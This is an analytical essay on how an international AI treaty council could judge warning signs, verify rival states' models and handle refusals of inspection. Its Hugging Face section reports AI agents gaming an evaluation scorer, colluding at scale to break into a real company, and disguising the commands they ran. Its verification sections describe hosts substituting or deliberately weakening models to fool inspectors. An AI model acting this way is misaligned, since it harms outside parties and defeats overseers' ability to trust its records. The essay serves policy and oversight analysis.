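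Anthropic also tested judgement, the skill it thinks its models still lack most. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A council shown only the 64% could easily conclude that the model had better judgement than the researchers.

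### How much time a halt needs

The argument for acting on early warning signs assumes that waiting for the capability itself may leave too little time to prevent the consequences, that the signs reliably appear before the capability does, and that an early halt does less harm than a late one.

The premise about time has some support from the speed of recent progress. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, warns that many of AI's potential risks have not emerged yet but could do so quickly. How early a council must act depends on how fast the ability is growing and how long the council takes to respond. Let *L* be the level the treaty wants to prevent, *D* the time in which the ability doubles, and *T* the time that testing, deciding and halting take together. The council must start when the ability reaches

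*L* × 2^(−*T*/*D*)

Suppose governments want to halt training before any model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks models can complete has recently doubled roughly every four months. If the response takes six months, that length will double one and a half times before training stops, so the council has to act when models can complete tasks of 160 × 2^(−6/4), or about 57, hours.

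| Doubling time | Response takes 3 months | Response takes 6 months | Response takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the earlier trend) | 119 hours | 88 hours | 49 hours |
| 4 months (the recent trend) | 95 hours | 57 hours | 20 hours |
| 2 months (if progress accelerates) | 57 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |

A council that halved its response time from six months to three could wait until 95 hours and would order fewer unnecessary halts. Governments have much more control over their own procedures than over the pace of AI, so responding faster is probably the easiest improvement for them to make.

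The calculation also requires measuring a time horizon of 57 hours, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least" 16 hours. If time horizons double every four months, they take a little over seven months to grow from 16 hours to 57. If the true figure for Mythos Preview was close to 16 hours that spring, frontier models could pass 57 hours around the end of 2026, and METR's May tasks could not confirm it. A council that acted at 16 hours, the last point it could measure well, would start about 13 months before the 160-hour limit, though it needed only six. Longer test tasks would be expensive, but much less so than seven unnecessary months of halted training.

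Progress may also be uneven. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues, based on an index of many benchmarks, that Anthropic achieved about half a year's normal progress in two months with Mythos Preview. A similar jump just after a model reached 57 hours would leave the council two months instead of six. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautions that one such result might come from an unusually large increase in training computation that the company cannot repeat. The trend could also flatten, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. If it flattened at 100 hours, a halt that began at 57 would have prevented nothing.

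How quickly governments need to act also depends on the danger. If a model that can help novices make weapons runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can restrict access within hours, so governments can take longer to decide whether to halt training. The case for speed is much stronger under the research clause, because the feedback loop could begin while the council is still deciding.

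### Signals without the expected outcome

A warning sign can reliably appear before a dangerous capability and still not justify a halt. For example, every model that can do AI research can presumably write code, but many models that write code well cannot do AI research. The council needs to know how often the dangerous capability follows the warning sign soon enough to matter.

A biology trial gives reason for caution about acting on early warning signs alone. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were adding safeguards as a precaution. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical laboratory work with or without AI models from that period. Of the participants with AI help, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

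These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few for a firm conclusion. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI help runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Still, most participants did not succeed in the laboratory, so good performance on paper is not proof that novices will succeed there. The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable than those it tested.

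Anthropic's figures on its own research show a different kind of mismatch. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company rates tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AL3 means that AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work was at AL5.

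Despite this rise, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, although it had made the work significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The two findings are compatible, because the share of work that AI leads does not measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic makes a similar point about bottlenecks, such as its staff now producing code faster than people can review it. The figures are therefore poor evidence that a feedback loop has begun, but better evidence that one could begin, since further automation could remove the bottlenecks one by one.

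A council should also ask how a developer produced its figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic can repeat this method every month, but a council would want people to check a sample, especially if a high rating could halt the company's training.

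Some warning signs are no longer informative because models have already passed the tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. A treaty that used the saturated tests as warning signs would already have been triggered, and the tests could not show whether the danger was two months or five years away.

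### Whether an early halt is cheaper

An early halt is more likely than a late one to be unnecessary, and it lasts longer if both would end at the same time. Its supporters therefore need to show that the additional harm it prevents outweighs the additional losses it causes.

Let *p* now be the probability that the capability will arrive if training continues, and suppose that a halt costs *F* whenever it starts. An early halt averts a share *e*₁ of the harm *M*, and a late one averts a smaller share *e*₂. A council that halts early pays *F* for certain. One that waits pays *F* only if the capability arrives, but then suffers more of the harm. Acting early has the lower expected cost when

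*p*(*e*₁ − *e*₂)*M* > (1 − *p*)*F*

If *M* is 50 times *F*, and an early halt averts 80% of the harm while a late one averts 40%, acting early is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 5%. If a late halt averts 75%, that threshold rises to about 29%. The case for acting on early warning signs therefore depends less on how severe the danger is than supporters might suppose, and more on how much protection governments would lose by waiting. That loss is probably large for a model that could speed up AI research or be stolen, and small for one whose developer can switch off its dangerous uses.

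The calculation assumes that the council will recognise the capability as soon as it appears, which favours waiting. It also favours early action by treating both halts as equally costly. If the early halt cost 50% more, the threshold in the first example would rise from about 5% to 7%.

Karnofsky would reserve agreed thresholds mainly for measures that are burdensome or take a long time to prepare, and a halt on frontier training is both. Easy precautions can start as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible. Some of these, such as preparing a laboratory trial before anyone needs its result, shorten the council's response time.

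### What the Hugging Face attack showed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed public example of what a council might treat as a warning sign. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an AI agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened from the agents' transcripts and messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

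Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

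The attack is in one way stronger evidence of cyber capability than success on AISI's simulated network, because Hugging Face is a real company and the simulated network has no defenders. Early on 11 July an agent found that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server disclose unrelated data. By that afternoon another agent was running its own code on the company's servers. The agents also had some luck, because one had found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet.

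The attack also suggests that testing one agent at a time can underestimate a model. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached the milestones the group reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. A clause about what a model "can" do should therefore cover what many copies can do together, and testers should test copies in groups.

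The attack is only a precursor signal for the research clause. The agents chose lines of investigation, divided up the work and built on one another's results without human direction, all of which an AI researcher has to do. However, they were studying how to cheat a scorer, not how to improve a model, and some of their main projects failed. For example, they never managed to replace an impossible task with an easier version.

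The incident is more alarming as evidence about control. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet of 533 active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent ran one command while making it look as if it was running another. These cases were small experiments meant to fool the scorer, but a council would rely on the same kind of record to decide what a model had done.

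OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running under reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but Wijk and colleagues did not check the report's claims. Even if this one is true, it is more reassuring about released products than about training, because the failure happened inside OpenAI's research systems. Under a clause about unacceptable risk, the incident would count heavily against those systems.

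Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, takes the much stronger view that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, because of the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She treats these as questions of what agents are inclined to do, separate from what they are able to do. She also expects that within about six months frontier agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. That is the whole response time in the earlier example, so a council that shared her view would have had to start at once. But her forecast is one investigator's judgement, and the agents in this incident made little effort to hide from people.

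There were warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. No treaty body could have acted on these signs, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about them. A rule for acting on early signs would have achieved nothing in this case unless OpenAI also had a duty to report them.

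Investigations also take time. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on a single week of events, and published 46 days after the attack on Hugging Face's servers began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, including into whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, could take weeks or months. OpenAI paused some training before anyone had finished such an inquiry.

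Counting incidents is a poor substitute for investigating them. In August, Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion agent actions, or about one in 47,000. If the company ran twice as many agents that behaved the same way, the number of blocked actions would double without any new danger. A treaty that tracked incidents should use rates, and should treat a single severe incident separately from thousands of minor ones.

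### Agreed indicators or very hard tests

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants governments to act before dangerous capabilities arrive. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the United States and China agree on a list of early indicators. Her examples include rapid growth in AI's share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in computing, and development practices that make it harder to see what AI systems are doing. When the indicators show a danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

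This fits the lead-time calculation well, and two rivals may find it easier to agree on catastrophes they both fear than on a permanent speed limit. But "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" are as open to dispute as "reasonable grounds". The comparison with safeguards also requires the council to estimate how fast two things are improving. Some indicators are easy to manipulate. A developer could lower its automation rating by having an employee approve each step, without slowing the work.

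Karnofsky's limit evals would give better evidence that a capability exists. His threshold for AI research is a model that can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar total cost. But he acknowledges that some research tasks may take months to evaluate. If such a test took six months, a council that waited for the result would have used all the time in the example before it began to deliberate.

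His threshold can also be met if AI, by any means, makes progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024. This would cover a system that speeds up research without working as people do. The signal is based on a trend, but it comes late because progress has to accelerate before anyone can observe the acceleration.

The proposals work better together. After an indicator such as a 57-hour time horizon, the developer could be required to start the limit eval immediately and postpone any larger training run until the result is known. A positive result would justify a halt. A strong indicator alone would also justify one if the developer refused to run the test or too little time remained to finish it. A negative result would have the weaknesses of any failed test, but on a test this hard it would be good evidence that the alarm was premature.

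### Adding weak signals together

Council members may want to order a halt because several indicators have risen at once, even though none is convincing alone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* supports part of this approach. It finds that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, and recommends using several that make up for one another's weaknesses.

Suppose the council starts with a 5% probability that the capability will arrive within six months, then sees all five kinds of signal, each three times as likely if the capability is coming as if it is not. If the signals are independent whether or not the capability is coming, the odds rise by a factor of 3^5, or 243, and the probability becomes 93%. If all five have a single cause and the other four add no information to the first, the odds rise only threefold and the probability becomes 14%. A council that required the capability to be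 more likely than not would halt training in the first case and let it continue in the second.

One cause could easily produce most of the early warning signs. If a developer buys many more chips, its computing total rises and it can train a larger model, which scores better on component skills and extends the trend in task length. The company's staff give the better model more of their work, so the automation rating rises too. With more agents running, incidents become more common.

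Signals that rise together can still be evidence, since an approaching capability would raise them all, but something harmless could also do so. The council should therefore write down the most plausible harmless explanation for each signal and count signals that share an explanation as one. In the example, if more chips could explain four of the signals but not the fifth, agents hiding their commands from a scorer, the council has two pieces of evidence instead of five, and the probability is 32%. That would still justify a halt at a 10% threshold, but not under a "more likely than not" standard.

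## Evidence about models held by a rival state

Most of these warning signs appear inside AI companies. A government can require its own developers to report them, but for a foreign model it has to rely on what it can observe from outside or what the rival agrees to show. The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much access each requires.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open about unreleased models |
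|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and chip sales | Roughly how much computing a developer could use | Whether such a model exists and what it can do |
| Public statements | What the developer is willing to claim | Whatever the developer leaves out |
| Public interface of a released model | That the system can do at least what it did in the test | Whether the developer uses something stronger itself |
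| Downloaded parameters | What the model can do with thorough elicitation | How far the developer has advanced beyond this model |
| Supervised test on the host's machines | How the model the host supplied performed under the conditions it allowed | Whether the host has a stronger model or altered this one |
| Continuing access inside the developer | Which models the developer has and how its staff use them | Models at sites or companies that the host has not declared |

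Testers can usually learn more about a model from its downloaded parameters than from a supervised test. But they can only download models that developers have released, so more access doesn't always mean better evidence.

### Watching from outside

Suppose satellite images and electricity records suggest that a data centre draws 100 megawatts. If each advanced chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site could hold about 71,000 chips. That many H100s, running at 40% of full speed, would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about ten hours. Analysts would know that the site could break the limit, but not whether its chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

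Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think power use would be a poor way to tell training apart from other activities if a state were trying to hide it. They suggest tracking chips through the supply chain, since secret data centres may be hard to detect. It may also be unclear who is using a known data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* describes Chinese companies renting computing power elsewhere in Asia.

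An accurate count of chips would still be weak evidence of capability. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power but leads by only about six months. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often overestimate China's position because they mistake resources for useful capabilities.

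A developer's public statements depend on what it wants, and today it usually wants its models to look capable. Under a treaty, a developer's admission that an unreleased model was dangerous would be stronger evidence than it is today, because the admission could stop its training.

Foreign testers can set a model their own problems through a public interface. But the developer can see the questions, change the model behind the interface, add refusals or close the testers' accounts. Solving a problem is therefore much stronger evidence that the model has a capability than failing is that it lacks one.

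UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had limited access when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's parameters. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests and estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 software flaws. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

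Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten runs. If the testers had stopped after five runs, they would have had an even chance of missing that success. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the parameters, so testers can now run the model as many times as they can afford.

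### What tests of open-weight models show

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on cloud computers with the settings its developer recommends. CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, used comparable agent software and token budgets for every model, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a configuration error. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two.

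The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. On a public science benchmark, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has not published, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material resembling the public tests. But the model also scored 32% to Opus 4.6's 46% on a cyber benchmark built from challenges on an existing platform, so it may simply be weaker at long practical tasks.

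CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from school testing, which estimates each model's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, δ, together. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 200 points higher than another has roughly three times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. If GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 would have about a 7% chance.

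The eight-month figure gives equal weight to cyber, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, so the gap could be smaller in the one ability a treaty covers. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

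UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, and one almost seven months older on the simulated network. UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their full ability. It also could not tell whether a model that stopped partway through the network attack lacked cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

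AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. A model four months behind in cyber could be a year behind in AI research, or level with the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared a newer model, GLM-5.3, with the closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index, but Tom's Hardware described what seems to be the same estimate as a gap "in intelligence".

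Other measures give a very different impression. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which a later DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A 3% gap in scores and a gap of several months can both be accurate, especially near the top of a benchmark, where large improvements may add only a few points. A council could not determine from either figure whether the model could do AI research without human help.

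Beijing could object that CAISI works for a rival government with other interests in the results. Reuters' *US tests Chinese AI models for ideological bias favoring Beijing, memo reveals* describes American officials grading Chinese models on political questions, and CAISI reported censorship rates alongside its capability scores for an earlier Kimi model. Other testers can check the results for an open-weight model, but they cannot repeat PortBench because CAISI keeps the questions private to stop developers training on them. A neutral body could hold such questions and run the tests for both governments.

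China cannot test the leading American models in the same way because their developers keep the parameters private. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they tested the American models with safeguards disabled. A Chinese institute using the public versions would face those safeguards. A treaty that relied on downloaded parameters would therefore expose Chinese developers to much closer examination than American developers, and give the Chinese developers a reason to stop publishing their parameters.

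Tests of released models also leave the gap between laboratories uncertain. If a Chinese release matches an American model released six months earlier, the real gap depends on how long each developer held its model back. It was eight months if the American developer waited three months and the Chinese developer one, and four months if the delays were reversed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow American work closely. This dependence makes a secret Chinese model far ahead of the American frontier less likely, but a council could not rule one out.

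### When a correct score misleads

Foreign inspectors would probably have to test an unreleased model on machines that the host controls. The host might supply an older model, or train the right one to fail certain tasks. It might also supply the right model unaltered but allow too few tokens, provide an outdated harness or forbid further training. In any of these cases, the inspectors could record every answer correctly and still misjudge what the unreleased model can do.

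The earlier example, with its 5% prior, 80% sensitivity and 10% false-positive rate, shows how the chance of substitution weakens a negative result. Suppose a host that has a capable model would substitute a harmless one half the time. The test would then flag only 45% of hosts that have the capability, and a negative result would leave a 3.1% chance that the host has it, compared with 1.2% if the host were honest. If the host always made the substitution, the probability would stay at 5% whatever the result. Under a 2% threshold, a negative result would not be enough to clear the host once the chance of substitution exceeded about 21%.

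Limits on elicitation are harder to interpret, because an honest host might impose them too. Letting inspectors train a model further could reveal how the developer built it, and tests that use billions of tokens cost money. If a minimum amount of elicitation were set in advance, the council could treat a test that fell short of it as incomplete instead of negative.

### Proving that an evaluation is authentic

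Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in evaluating another country's models: making sure the testers have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. For the first two, they suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that could run only code both sides had approved. The host country would load its model, the testers would load their test, and neither side would see the other's secrets.

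To confirm that this was the right model, the chip could compute a fingerprint of the model's code and parameters, a short string that changes if anyone alters them. The visitors would compare it with the fingerprint of the model the host was training or using. Nvidia's chips offer a form of this technology, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. A host that extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports.

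The table gives their assessment of the main methods, as of November 2024.

| Method | Possible contribution | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Check a wide range of claims about models and data centres | Usable without new technology, if the host grants access |
| Trusted execution environments | Show that the agreed model took the agreed test | Basic versions likely soon, but perhaps not secure against states |
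| Repeating part of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust | Check a developer's records of what its chips did | Needs a jointly trusted data centre, which would be hard to create |
| Tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips | Compare a chip's memory with the work its owner declared | One version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips |
| Evaluation by an AI system both sides trust | Check complex properties without revealing secrets | Depends on favourable progress in AI |

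A matching fingerprint would not show that the host lacks a stronger model. To show that, inspectors would have to trace how the host used its chips. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and its records account for 20 million of them. With the chips running at 40% of full speed, the missing 7% could supply about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice MIRI's limit. So the records would have to be almost complete, and inspectors would still need to know about every data centre. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a forum post, lists hidden Chinese data centres among the questions American planners would need to answer.

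Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but they think physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Even perfect authentication would not resolve the third difficulty, because a sealed chip can prove that a model took a test but not that the test was a good one.

Governments could practise inspecting each other's models before a crisis. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) point to the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union make progress on arms control. Scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. An AI version could use open-weight models. The host would secretly substitute or weaken the model in some trials, and afterwards both sides would count how many of these changes the visitors noticed. This would give the council a measured detection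 rate.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedded evaluators would have much deeper access than visiting testers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team from an outside organisation such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compares the team to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

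Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who could see every snapshot would also be hard to fool with an old or altered model, because they could compare it with the one the staff were using.

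The evaluators' independence is less certain. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports a California legislator's concern that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, would bar companies from owning their evaluators, giving them other significant business or making payment depend on the findings. It also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. These conditions would help, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedding may achieve little if the findings do not influence a company's decisions.

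Shlomit Wagman, who proposed the shared list of early indicators, also points out that embedded evaluators do not solve verification between states. Under the current commitments, an American nonprofit working inside an American company has no duty to inform Beijing, and Beijing has little reason to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. China has no equivalent arrangement. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role during development.

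The evaluators could come from the rival states themselves. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI laboratories with read-only access to their records. It claims that human inspectors could verify limits on AI development now, without waiting for tamper-proof chips, which is probably true for laboratories that both governments know about. Inspectors with read-only access could not change records, but they could still memorise a training method and take it home. Inspectors from neutral countries would reduce that risk, but they might lack the expertise to recognise what they were seeing. Neither group would find a laboratory that the host had kept secret.

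### What a refusal of access means

A rival state may refuse to provide any of this evidence. An adverse inference treats that refusal as a sign that the evidence would have counted against the state withholding it. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence allow international arbitrators to draw a similar inference when a party withholds a document "without satisfactory explanation". The judges in the Corfu Channel case went less far, only letting Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

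How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state has the capability, and that a state with it would refuse 80% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the probability that the state has the capability to 46%. If secrecy would lead an innocent state to refuse 40% of the time, a refusal raises it only to 9.5%.

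Innocent states could refuse an inspection for several reasons. A developer may fear that inspectors will steal parameters worth billions of dollars. An army may need to hide a low score on a cyber test, because a rival would learn from it how little it has to fear. A government may also suspect the motive for the inspection. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

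The council can make these explanations less plausible by offering a safer form of access. The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access procedure lets a state cover sensitive equipment and shut down computers during a short-notice inspection, if it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has complied. An AI treaty could offer a sealed test that reported only pass or fail. If this cut the share of innocent states that refuse from 40% to 10%, a refusal would raise the prior to 30%. Commercial secrecy would then be a weak excuse, because the test would reveal nothing about how the developer built the model. Military secrecy would remain a stronger one, because even a pass or fail result could be sensitive.

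Two disputes over weapons show why refusing inspection should not be enough on its own to trigger a halt. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two sites, claiming they were military. The agency's analysis of samples had already suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA's governing board found North Korea in breach of its obligations and reported that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, but it did not claim to know that any had. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iraq also obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, yet after the 2003 invasion American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have them. An AI developer that had fallen behind could similarly refuse a test to keep rivals believing that its models might be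 more capable than they are.

A low threshold makes the inference from refusal especially easy to abuse. If the prior is already 5% and the treaty requires a halt above 5%, a refusal would stop training even if it were only slightly more likely from a state with the capability than from one without it. A government could then halt its rival's training by demanding access that no state would grant.

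A refusal should therefore lead first to further inspection. The host would have a fixed time to propose another way of answering the same question, and would have to postpone any larger training run until it did. If it rejected every reasonable alternative, the council could count the refusal towards a finding of capability, but only alongside independent evidence, such as unexplained chip-hours or a credible account from an employee. The council could separately penalise the state for breaking its duty to give access, without deciding what the model could do.

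## Secret and hazardous evidence

An employee who tells a foreign government about a secret model may go to prison if identified. That government will want to hide the employee's identity, and perhaps the report itself, even from the council it is asking to order a halt. Other evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish, and who should see a piece of evidence depends on why it is secret.

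A state that protects an intelligence source is mainly hiding it from the accused state. The source may be a person or a piece of equipment, since a sharp satellite picture reveals what the camera can do. The accuser may show the evidence to a few allies, or make the allegation public without explaining how it knows.

Hazardous results need different handling from secret ones. Suppose testers find that a model gives an amateur working instructions for growing a pathogen. The transcript is the best evidence of the capability, but it also contains the instructions. The developer can safely see it because the developer owns the model and could produce the same transcript. Most council members should not see it, and few could judge it. A handful of biologists could read it and give the council their conclusion.

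Commercial secrets, such as a new training method, have to be kept from competitors and from inspectors whose own country has AI companies. The treaty body's permanent staff could read them if they agreed not to work for a developer for some years afterwards. Training methods go out of date, so the full evidence about them might be publishable after a few years, unlike instructions for growing a pathogen, which stay dangerous.

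An accused state can usually answer the last two kinds of evidence, because they concern its own models. Secret intelligence is harder to answer, and two disputes over weapons show how much it matters whether anyone can check it.

### North Korea in 1993

The IAEA had its own evidence against North Korea before it used anyone else's. North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and found that the two did not match. This implied that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, the IAEA (1993) compared the plutonium and waste to mismatched gloves. Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

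The secret evidence came from American satellites. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials into a building near its reprocessing plant and told them the building had one storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, later hidden by landscaping, with the layout of a waste store. Other pictures showed a second site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

In February 1993 the IAEA's board met in closed session and saw the pictures together with the sample results. China sat on the board, so the United States had let a rival see the pictures. In an account published by the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalled that they were enough to win the board's support for an inspection.

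North Korea objected that the IAEA was using information from a third party. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. North Korea could have answered the allegation by opening the basement, without knowing anything about American satellites.

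North Korea refused the inspection, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's board found the country in breach based on its refusal of access, which nobody disputed. Inspections stopped in September, and the IAEA later reported that its safeguards in the country had deteriorated further. The agency had good grounds for an inspection because of the secret pictures, but it had no way to carry one out.

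### Iraq in 2003

Ten years later Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general during the North Korean dispute, led UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons. In the transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), he attributes the claim mainly to an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supervised one of the factories, and says three other sources supported the engineer's account.

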